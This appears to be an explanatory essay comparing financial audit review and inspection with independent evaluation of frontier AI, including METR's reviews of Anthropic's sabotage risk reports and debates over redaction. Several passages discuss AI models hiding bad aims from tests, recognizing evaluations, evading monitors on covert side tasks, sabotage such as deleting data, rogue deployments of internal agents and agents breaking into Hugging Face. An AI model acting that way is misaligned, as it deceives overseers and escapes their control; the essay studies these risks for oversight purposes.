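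It is hard to know how many problems reviewers prevent, because inspectors look at finished audits that a reviewer has approved. They can count the errors the reviewer missed but not the ones the reviewer caught.

### Two firms on one audit

France requires companies that publish group accounts to hire two audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign one opinion. This should make it harder for a client to talk its auditor into a favorable judgment, but the evidence is mixed.

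In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009), Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen found that French companies with two large international auditors were the least likely to use accounting adjustments that inflated profits. However, the study compared different pairs of auditors, so it cannot show whether two are better than one. Zerni and colleagues (2012) found better accounts at Swedish companies that chose joint audits, but companies that choose a second auditor may be more careful anyway. Denmark allows a better comparison because it dropped its joint audit requirement in 2005, and Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found no significant loss of audit quality after the change.

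A second firm can make an audit worse. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) showed in a theoretical model that each firm may do less work, hoping the other will do it, and that the client can side with whichever firm gives the more convenient answer. Two AI evaluators who signed a single report would also be tempted to leave work to each other.

### What inspection results measure

PCAOB inspectors read parts of selected audit files and report how many audits had a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it issued the report. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six largest US firms:

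| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Smaller firms generally do worse. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for 2024 across all the firms it inspects.

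Inspectors mostly choose audits they think are risky, so these are not error rates for all audits. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four. Over three years, 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits chosen for risk (about 15%) were deficient, compared with 3 of the other 45 (about 7%). The numbers are small, but the gap is in the expected direction.

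A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors have only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, so they often can't tell. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, inspectors found that the firm had tested too small a sample of revenue, but the revenue figure might still have been right. An audit with no reported deficiency may still have one, since inspectors read only part of each file.

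The sharp fall in 2025 has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at about 1 in 14,000. The remaining possibilities are that the audits got better, the inspectors chose easier ones, or the regulator became more lenient. Deloitte's mix of risk-based and random selections was almost the same in both years, so a change in the mix does not explain its improvement.

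The writer suspects leniency but admits that this is speculation. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the four reports carry dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. EY instead credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A count of the findings that the board dropped between draft and final reports would help show whether it was lenient, but the law keeps that information confidential.

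British results look steadier. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its latest cycle and found that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA (2026). But the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three, a change the 79% figure doesn't show. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) says that problems at the largest firms keep arising in areas that need significant judgment and a robust challenge to management, such as valuations and provisions.

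### Judging a decision after the outcome

An inspector may already know that the company failed, which makes it hard to judge fairly what the auditor should have seen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate the chance of each outcome. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Others, who were told that the British had won, said they would have given it about 57%.

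Lowe and Reckers (1994) found a similar effect when people acting as jurors evaluated an auditor's decision. The effect was smaller when they were asked to consider other ways events could have turned out. The PCAOB's definition of a deficiency also helps, because it concerns the evidence the firm had when it issued its report. An inspector could go further and grade the file before learning what happened to the company.

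### The leaked inspection list at KPMG

Inspectors learn about a firm's ordinary work only if the firm doesn't know which files they will read. In 2015, after doing badly in PCAOB inspections, KPMG hired a PCAOB staff member who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Another recruit got later lists from a contact who still worked at the PCAOB.

In 2016, senior people at KPMG used the information to organize reviews of audits on the list. Staff revised some of the work papers after the firm had issued its audit reports. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported the leak. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over staff who had cheated on training exams.

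The inspectors would have judged the firm by a handful of specially prepared files. If an AI developer knew which of its 200 benchmark results a reviewer planned to rerun, it could specially prepare those too. The reviewer should choose the results at random, as late as possible, and tell few people which ones.

### Goldman Sachs and AIG

A second opinion can also come from the other side of a deal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurer AIG sold credit default swaps protecting banks against losses on nearly $80 billion of complex debt, much of it backed by mortgages. If the debt lost value, many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security. The two sides therefore had to agree on prices for debt that hardly anyone was trading.

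On July 27, 2007, Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion. AIG thought Goldman's prices were far too low and disputed the demand. By late November, Goldman wanted $3 billion in total, and AIG had handed over $2 billion but still did not accept the prices. Both companies had a stake in the prices, since lower ones brought Goldman more cash and gave AIG a larger loss.

AIG also had a dissenter inside the company. Joseph St. Denis, an accountant in the unit that sold the swaps, resigned that autumn. He later told Congress that the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, had kept him out of the valuation and told him, "I was concerned that you would pollute the process."

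PwC, AIG's auditor, warned executives on November 29 that the company might have a material weakness in its controls over these contracts. Six days later, AIG's managers told investors they were confident in AIG's valuations. Cassano said that when he told banks AIG disagreed with their numbers, they said "Oh" and went away.

In February 2008, AIG disclosed that PwC had found a material weakness. AIG also raised its estimate of its swap losses for October and November from about $1.1 billion to $4.9 billion. The lower estimate had included an adjustment for a supposed difference between the price of the debt and the price of insuring it, but AIG could not support the adjustment with market data. The loss on the swaps for all of 2007 was about $11.5 billion. The US government rescued AIG in September 2008.

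Goldman's prices were partly a bargaining position and partly evidence of value, but AIG treated them only as a bargaining position. When two expert valuers differ by billions of dollars, an auditor can ask each to explain the gap and check whose explanation holds up. PwC, AIG's auditor, did not do this. It could find a weakness in AIG's controls without deciding that Goldman's prices were right, but its warning took more than ten weeks to reach investors.

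Later events don't show what a buyer would have paid in November 2007. AIG's collapse makes Goldman look obviously right, but the New York Fed bought much of the underlying debt in late 2008 for about half its face value and eventually made $6.6 billion on it, which points the other way.

### Two reviews of the pilot sabotage report

AI developers have begun to use second reviewers too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR.

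| | Internal team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same information as the report's authors | The full report, the internal team's draft review, some internal evidence and answers to questions |
| Work | Checked the facts and reanalyzed many of the results | Graded each claim, drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models and interviewed one employee |
| View of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed |
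| Main disagreement | Some of the framing | Whether the model could hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing |

The description of the internal review comes from Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was bad at hiding its reasoning on complex tasks, so a secret motive would have shown up somewhere. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised a more specific objection, that keeping quiet about a motive might not be a complex task. Training could have taught the model to do it by habit, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to. The model might also recognize tests just as effortlessly.

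METR still thought this unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The objection lowered METR's confidence a little but didn't change its conclusion.

The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be. METR received the internal team's draft soon after starting its own work, and most of the evidence came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had made an error in that evidence, both reviews could have repeated it. METR could not verify some of the figures directly, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

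METR did find one important error by asking for details. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions but stop writing them down. After METR's questions, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged that the questions had exposed miscommunication inside the company.

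Another of METR's checks was less successful. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. Although one interview can reveal a false answer, it does little to rule one out, especially if people with doubts are less likely to volunteer.

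Even the agreement on the conclusion was slightly imprecise. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic treated those as different ratings. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had said that it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough for the report's authors to agree on a probability.

### Reviewing successive versions

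Anthropic revised the pilot report in response to the reviews before publishing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9. Readers therefore saw METR's opinion of a report that METR had already helped improve. In financial audits, too, companies usually correct the errors their auditors find before publishing their accounts.

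METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the original from February 11, 2026, and a revision from March 3. METR recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. In the later review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

One of the dropped issues was where dangerous aims might come from. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that other stages of training could also produce such aims. After Anthropic's revisions, METR went from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims.

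METR kept its two main objections after the revisions. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognized the alignment tests as tests, and it saw little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. In both reviews, METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

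Anthropic also tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws. A good auditor likewise treats an error as a sign that there may be others, even when correcting it would help the client.

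### Internal auditors and the missing inspector

Anthropic's stress-testing team resembles an engagement quality reviewer because it examines a particular argument before publication. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader links its work to the internal review that the company's safety policy requires. Internal audit, which the White House accord calls for, is broader. It covers all of a company's controls throughout the year, and its staff report to the board so that the managers they check can't easily overrule them.

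Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that an internal audit team could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that the team could slow the company down, that senior managers could capture it, and that its value would depend on the people in it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening for dangerous requests is the kind of problem internal auditors should find, because finding it required someone to check whether a safeguard was running.

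No organization now inspects AI evaluators' files, so outsiders can criticize only what the evaluators publish. PCAOB staff can demand KPMG's work papers on a bank, but nobody has a similar right to see METR's papers on Anthropic.

Evaluators could inspect one another until a public inspector exists, but accountants' experience with this is discouraging. Before Congress created the PCAOB, large US audit firms reviewed each other's work. Firms that expect to review each other again have a reason to be lenient. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favorable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

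### A blind evaluation by two teams

Nobody has measured how much the conclusion of a frontier AI evaluation depends on who carries it out. Asking many evaluators to judge the same file would answer part of the question. But evaluators also choose which tests to run and which documents to request, so a full experiment needs two teams that gather their own evidence. It could work like this:

1. An organizer writes down the exact claims to judge, such as "this model could complete a specified sabotage task unnoticed," and how each team should express its answer.
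2. Two teams get the same model, access, budget and deadline. Neither sees the developer's conclusions or talks to the other.
3. Each team gives a probability for every claim, with its reasons, and the organizer seals the answers.
4. The teams exchange all their evidence and answer again, still privately.
5. Only then do they discuss their differences and publish both sets of answers.

The second round shows why the teams disagreed. If their answers converge once both teams have the same evidence, they had mostly found different things. If their answers still differ, the teams interpret the same evidence differently, which is much closer to irreducible judgment.

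Here are invented first-round answers from two teams:

| Claim | Team A | Team B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |

Because the probabilities are small and vary widely, a sensible average of the ratios is their geometric mean (the sixth root of their product), which is 2. Team B is therefore typically twice as worried as Team A. The ratios vary around that average by a factor of about 2.4 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). An organizer who knew that Team B was generally more worried could adjust for that, but could not predict the remaining variation from claim to claim.

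If a probability above 3% triggered stronger safeguards, the teams would disagree about claims 1 and 5, so the choice of evaluator would decide two of the six results. Team A would be the stricter evaluator on claim 5, even though it is less worried overall.

Six claims are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the average ratio runs from about 0.8 to 5, so Team B might not be more worried in general. Quadrupling the number of claims would roughly halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale. The result would still describe only these two teams, and the field has few others to recruit.

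The experiment should include some models with planted problems, so that it measures accuracy as well as agreement. To test its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The teams should not know which models have planted problems, or how many do.

The main obstacles to a second review are staff time and secrecy. METR's study of research acceleration took about 27 person-weeks, and a second team would need a similar amount of time. The developer would also have to show its confidential material to twice as many outsiders and answer two sets of questions without passing information between the teams. A trial on an older model would be easier because its secrets are less valuable and the trial would not delay a release.

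### Asking experts separately

Structured expert elicitation costs less because the experts all work from one set of evidence. In a common version, each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A moderator circulates the answers and reasons without names. The experts discuss them, then answer again in private, and the moderator combines the final answers. Anonymity makes the experts less likely to follow a senior person's opinion.

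The moderator can also test the experts. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts first answer related questions whose answers the moderator knows. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. An expert whose ranges are right on only four of ten questions is almost certainly overconfident, since someone who was right 90% of the time would do that badly on about one in 7,000 such tests. The moderator then gives that expert's estimates less weight. For an AI evaluation, the questions could come from unpublished test results.

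Ten experts working for two days each would use about four person-weeks. But any gap in the evidence would affect all of them, so they would probably agree more closely than two teams that had each done their own testing. A developer or regulator could start with the experts, then pay a second team to test the claims on which they still disagree widely. The second team should also test a few randomly chosen claims on which the experts agree, in case they are all relying on the same mistake.

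## Telling outsiders how uncertain the finding is

Reviewers and inspectors can read the auditor's file, but investors see only the published report. For decades, they learned little from it except whether the accounts had passed. The SEC generally won't accept annual accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so US public companies fix any problem that would lead to one before filing, and nearly all of them publish the same favorable opinion.

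Suppose one fund holds government bonds worth $509 million, and another holds the invented private loans, which its managers also value at $509 million. The funds' auditors give the same opinion in almost the same words. The first auditor could check the value against market prices. The second would have accepted any value from $450 million to $560 million, but an investor couldn't learn that from the opinion.

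### Critical and key audit matters

Regulators now make auditors describe the hardest parts of their work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a critical audit matter is one that the auditor raised, or should have raised, with the company's audit committee. It must concern a material part of the accounts and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment." The auditor has to name the matter, explain why it was so difficult, describe how the audit dealt with it and point to the relevant accounts. Saying what the work found is optional. The rule has applied to the largest companies since 2019 and to most others since the end of 2020. Registered investment funds are mostly exempt.

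The IAASB's *ISA 701* has similarly required auditors of listed companies to report "key audit matters" since the end of 2016. These are the issues that were most important in that year's audit.

Both bodies let auditors withhold some information. The PCAOB doesn't expect them to disclose facts the company hasn't published, unless they need those facts to explain the matter. In extremely rare cases, *ISA 701* lets an auditor leave out a matter if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the public benefit.

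In its February 2023 audit report on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, KPMG identified one critical audit matter, the bank's allowance for loans that borrowers might not repay. KPMG explained that the bank estimated the allowance with models of defaults and losses under several economic scenarios, then adjusted the results by judgment. It said that auditing the allowance took specialized skills and subjective judgment, and it listed its main procedures, including testing the bank's controls and having credit specialists examine the models and assumptions.

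KPMG did not say whether the allowance for loans, about $0.6 billion, looked high or low. It also did not give its own range or say how much a more pessimistic scenario would have changed the figure. KPMG could have written the same paragraph if the bank had set aside $0.5 billion or $0.8 billion and KPMG had accepted that amount.

The auditor did not list the $15 billion of unrecorded losses on the bank's bonds as a critical audit matter. This is partly because critical audit matters are defined as things that are hard to audit, and anyone could value those bonds from market data. But the bank could leave the losses out of its balance sheet only if it was able to hold the bonds until they matured, and that depended on its depositors. Another auditor might have found that judgment harder than the one about loan losses.

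### Ranges in the notes and KPMG's grades

Investors can also look for information about uncertainty in the company's own notes. For Level 3 assets, US accounting rules require public companies to disclose the range and average of the important unobservable inputs. The loan fund might report discount rates of "8% to 14%, average 10%." This range shows how the managers' rates varied between loans. It would be the same if the managers were completely sure of every rate, so it doesn't measure their uncertainty, although it can look as if it does.

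International rules come closer to showing outsiders how uncertain a figure is. If a reasonable change in an input would significantly change the value of a financial asset, the company has to disclose the effect. The loan fund would report that its loans, valued at $509 million, would be worth about $546 million if 20% of borrowers default and $472 million if 40% do. Readers would still need someone independent to tell them whether the managers' figure is optimistic or cautious.

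From 2013, Britain's Financial Reporting Council required auditors of large listed companies to describe the biggest risks in the accounts. In its report on the 2013 accounts of Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, KPMG went further and reported what it had found when it examined those risks. Profit on the company's long contracts depended on forecasts of revenue and costs many years ahead, and KPMG judged that the estimates resulted in "mildly cautious profit recognition." Its other grades included "balanced" and "mildly optimistic."

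A grade shows investors where a figure lies in the acceptable range. With a range of $450 million to $560 million, the loan fund's auditor could call $460 million cautious, $509 million balanced and $550 million optimistic, though all three would pass. Grades also show drift, so an investor who saw several estimates move from "balanced" to "optimistic" in one year would know what to ask about. The words still need definitions, as "very unlikely" does, because one auditor may call a figure "mildly optimistic" that another would call "balanced."

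Neither *AS 3101* nor *ISA 701* requires auditors to give a grade, and a company that expects to be graded as optimistic has little reason to want one.

### What investors and jurors make of the longer reports

Investors have mostly not reacted to the new paragraphs. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) studied the first extended reports in Britain and found no significant change in how investors responded to their publication. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) found that companies had already disclosed most of the risks the auditors described, which likely explains the lack of reaction. In the United States, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) also found no clear market reaction to critical audit matters. But companies did change the notes the auditors had pointed to, so investors may get some of the benefit through management's disclosures.

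Share prices may not react to this kind of information even if investors find it useful. If an auditor reveals that an estimate could be $50 million too high or too low, investors have no obvious reason to pay more or less for the shares. Experiments can detect subtler effects. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) found that nonprofessional investors were more likely to turn away from a company when they read about an uncertain fair value in the auditor's report than when the same information appeared in management's notes. The effect was weaker when the auditor also explained how it had resolved the matter.

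Readers learn less when auditors use standard wording. KPMG also audited Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and singled out loan losses there too. The two reports described the same difficulty and similar procedures but gave no findings, so they didn't help readers compare the banks.

The risk of being sued may encourage auditors to reuse the same text every year. Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell (2019) had people act as jurors and found that they judged an auditor more harshly for missing an error if the auditor had recently dropped a critical audit matter on the subject. An auditor who knows this will hesitate to delete last year's paragraph.

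Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether a warning protects the auditor. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016) found that disclosing a critical audit matter could make jurors less likely to hold the auditor liable, mainly when the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. Jurors may feel that investors were warned. Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found that critical audit matters increased liability when the accounting rule was precise. Jurors could reasonably ask why an auditor who knew about the problem and had a clear rule still missed the error.

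### Griffin's experiment

Extra disclosure might also change the audit itself. An auditor who knows that the notes explain the uncertainty may be less willing to insist on a better number. Griffin (2010), in *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, tested this by asking auditors whether they would require a client to correct a fair value that was probably misstated. Griffin varied three features of the case, which made eight versions, and each auditor saw one:

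| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the estimate | Level 2, observable in a market | Level 3, unobservable |
| Range of the likely misstatement | Narrow | Wide |
| Extra note explaining the estimate | Absent | Present |

Without the extra note, auditors were most likely to demand a correction when the inputs were Level 3 and the range was wide. With a narrow range, the type of input made no real difference. Griffin had expected this pattern because a wide range gives managers more room to choose a convenient figure, and unobservable inputs make that choice harder to catch.

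When the client added the note, the auditors were no longer stricter about the most uncertain estimates. Regulators had encouraged such notes to help investors judge the figures, but Griffin's result suggests that the notes could also lead auditors to leave worse figures in the accounts.

Auditors also asked for smaller corrections when the size of the misstatement was uncertain. They worked from the low end of the likely range instead of the middle, so for an overstatement of between $4 million and $16 million, they would tend to ask for a correction nearer $4 million than $10 million. This is less surprising than the effect of the note, because US rules also define a misstatement as the difference between the company's figure and the nearest end of the auditor's range.

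The note may not make up for the auditors' leniency. Readers can use it to correct the figure privately, but Griffin cites evidence that investors treat notes as less reliable than the figures in the accounts. Some readers can't use the note at all. If a lender can demand its money back when the booked value falls below $500 million, that right depends on the booked value, whatever the note contains. The experiment tested auditors' decisions about an invented client, so it doesn't show how often auditors are this lenient in real audits.

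An AI evaluator could make the same trade without noticing. A developer might call a risk "very low" in its summary and list serious limitations 80 pages later, and the evaluator might accept the label because the limitations are disclosed. Most people will read only the label. The evaluator can guard against this by judging the summary as if the later pages did not exist.

### METR's redaction statements

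METR's reports already explain more than most audit reports do, and some grade each of the developer's claims. However, METR often can't publish the evidence. Statements attached to its reports describe what the developer could remove, and those terms changed several times during 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. The table compares its terms with those of three later reports on Anthropic:

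| Report | What the company could do | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies' internal agents, May | Redact or anonymize its own information, or leave silently before approving any; no veto | Noted redactions only if they were highly relevant to the conclusions |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's summary, with METR signing off on the final text | That Anthropic had this opportunity |
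| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended heavily on it |

METR's May report stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything else important to the conclusions. METR also explained how much this statement depended on its own judgment. Companies had removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not consider them important enough to "qualify" the statement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons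 between companies.

A clean redaction statement therefore has the same weakness as a clean audit opinion, because readers can't tell an easy call from a close one. Companies could also leave silently, so although four appear in the report, a fifth could have joined, disliked what METR found and left without readers knowing. METR was unusually open about all this, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

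The November terms gave readers more information. Anthropic could remove most of the key evidence, but it could not stop METR from disclosing the removal. METR says its table of withheld evidence and its notes in the text cover every important redaction, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. METR also describes all the important redactions in its companion review of Anthropic's risk report.

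A developer may have good reasons to withhold its data, but it's hard to see why it should publish a firmer conclusion than the one it holds. In its August risk report, Anthropic expressed more confidence in public than in private that its speedup was below a factor of two. Brinsa considers this gap in confidence more important than the speedup itself. Disclosing the doubt that Anthropic left out would not have given a competitor any training method to copy.

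### The British committee's request

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who heads the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent Anthropic a letter about the November study. He asked for the full report by December 4, or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. The only reason White gave for any of the redactions was that the material was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

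Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it did not rule out showing them privately to a committee responsible for scrutinizing AI. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that White answered only the case for publication. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so it would not speed up AI development after reading the report. Anthropic could still worry about a leak or a later decision to publish. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Committee members would also need technical help to interpret the evidence, which METR's own staff found ambiguous. The UK AI Security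 Institute already works with Anthropic on model safety and security, so the institute's staff could read the full report and answer the committee's questions.

Mowshowitz accepts the redactions because he thinks the report would not have been released without them, though he would have preferred fewer. He wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

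Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September 2026 that evaluators should aim for "evidence transparency," publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged every difficult question correctly.

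Cotra thinks researchers don't yet know how to measure whether powerful models would try to escape human control. The industry will eventually need shared safety standards, and people can't write good ones if they have only the opinions of those who saw the data.

Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies could learn from each other.** Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Current system cards and risk reports seldom contain enough detail for another company to copy a monitoring method and see whether it works.
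- **Outside scientists could take part.** They would bring different ideas and different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company employees do from faster progress.
- **Readers could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator has to show its evidence and methods, a weak or overly friendly investigation is easier to spot.

Cotra cites METR's August 2026 investigation as a good but incomplete example. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine." That isn't true of the November study, because the most informative evidence is missing.

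The benefit to outside scientists seems the strongest of the three when judgment can't be eliminated. Competent people can then interpret the same evidence differently, and publishing it lets outsiders add their own interpretations to the evaluator's. This takes no extra work from the evaluator, whereas using a second team would take months of work.

### The case for keeping some evidence private

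Few people would want an evaluator to publish evidence that is dangerous in itself. A detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone else get past it, and the transcripts from a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon.

Evaluators can lose secrets even when they don't publish them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for accessing public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted material from most of its staff. An evaluator that works with several leading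 developers is an attractive target, so each developer has a reason to share as little as possible.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the redactions. The November study drew on data about Anthropic's training methods, computing power and unreleased models, which a rival could use to catch up. If faster AI progress is itself dangerous, publishing this data could do more harm than withholding it. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

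Forced disclosure might also discourage developers from looking for problems, because a developer that must publish every alarming test result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged this risk, and the risk of leaking competitive information, in an early paper on what companies should share.

This case conflicts most directly with Cotra's first benefit, helping other companies learn, because here that learning is the danger. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because only some of what companies learn is dangerous. If Google copied Anthropic's best method for catching a misbehaving agent, both companies' models would probably be safer. If it copied a method for training models with half the computing power, both companies might move faster. So evidence about safeguards should usually be public unless it helps attackers, while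 evidence about the speed of research needs more protection. The November study is therefore among the hardest cases for transparency, and most safety evaluations are easier.

### Cleared readers and lists of what is missing

One compromise is to let a few trusted people read the unredacted report and say whether the redactions were fair. For the 2025 pilot sabotage report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on Anthropic's redaction decisions. METR also received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in its review (METR 2026).

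Readers need to be told clearly to examine what is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic had marked no specific redactions for METR to comment on, so the omissions got less scrutiny than a few redacted lines might have.

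METR made the judgment in the November study, so the cleared reader should be someone else. That person could say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion, and whether Anthropic removed anything that would embarrass it but not help a rival. This would provide much of Cotra's third benefit, a check on the evaluator. It would do little for the other two, because everyone else would get a second opinion but still not see the evidence.

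PulseAugur's summary lists similar routes, in which developers share evidence with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A government body can act on what it learns, and a researcher may notice a flaw in the method, so the best recipient depends on what the developer is hiding.

A table of withheld evidence helps more people, and it is more useful if the evaluator also says how much that evidence mattered. Suppose an evaluator is estimating the chance that a company has doubled its pace of progress. The evaluator would say 45% based on the public evidence alone, but says 60% after including the withheld evidence. The odds rise from about 0.82 to 1.5, so the withheld evidence multiplied them by about 1.8.

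Readers can apply that factor to their own estimates. For someone who had put the chance at 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.46, or a chance of 31%. This lets readers use evidence they haven't seen, but it works only if the evaluator interpreted that evidence sensibly and readers haven't already allowed for it, for example by guessing that a company hides data only when the news is alarming. Readers would still learn much more from the factor than from a statement that the redactions were "important."

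Evaluators could also borrow KPMG's grades. When Anthropic said that its speedup was below two, METR could have graded the public wording as "optimistic," meaning that it was within the range but toward the reassuring end. Readers would then have known that the evidence supported a less reassuring reading, and the grade would have revealed nothing that competitors could use.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, particularly if the whole field is speeding up. The developer and evaluator could agree in advance to release each withheld item after 12 months unless the developer explains why it is still sensitive. The release would come too late to influence the decision the report was written for, but it would let outsiders check how well the evaluator had judged the withheld evidence.

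## Independence, payment and liability

When an evaluator can't publish its evidence, readers have to rely on its judgment. They have more reason to trust that judgment if the evaluator gains nothing from a favorable finding and would face consequences for careless work. Lawmakers have spent decades writing rules to create these conditions for financial auditors, but have only partly succeeded because the audited company still pays the auditor. AI evaluators are subject to few such rules.

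### When an opinion is misleading

An auditor's judgment can turn out badly even if a careful person would have made the same one. So courts and regulators also ask whether the auditor sincerely held the opinion, had a reasonable basis for it and followed professional standards.

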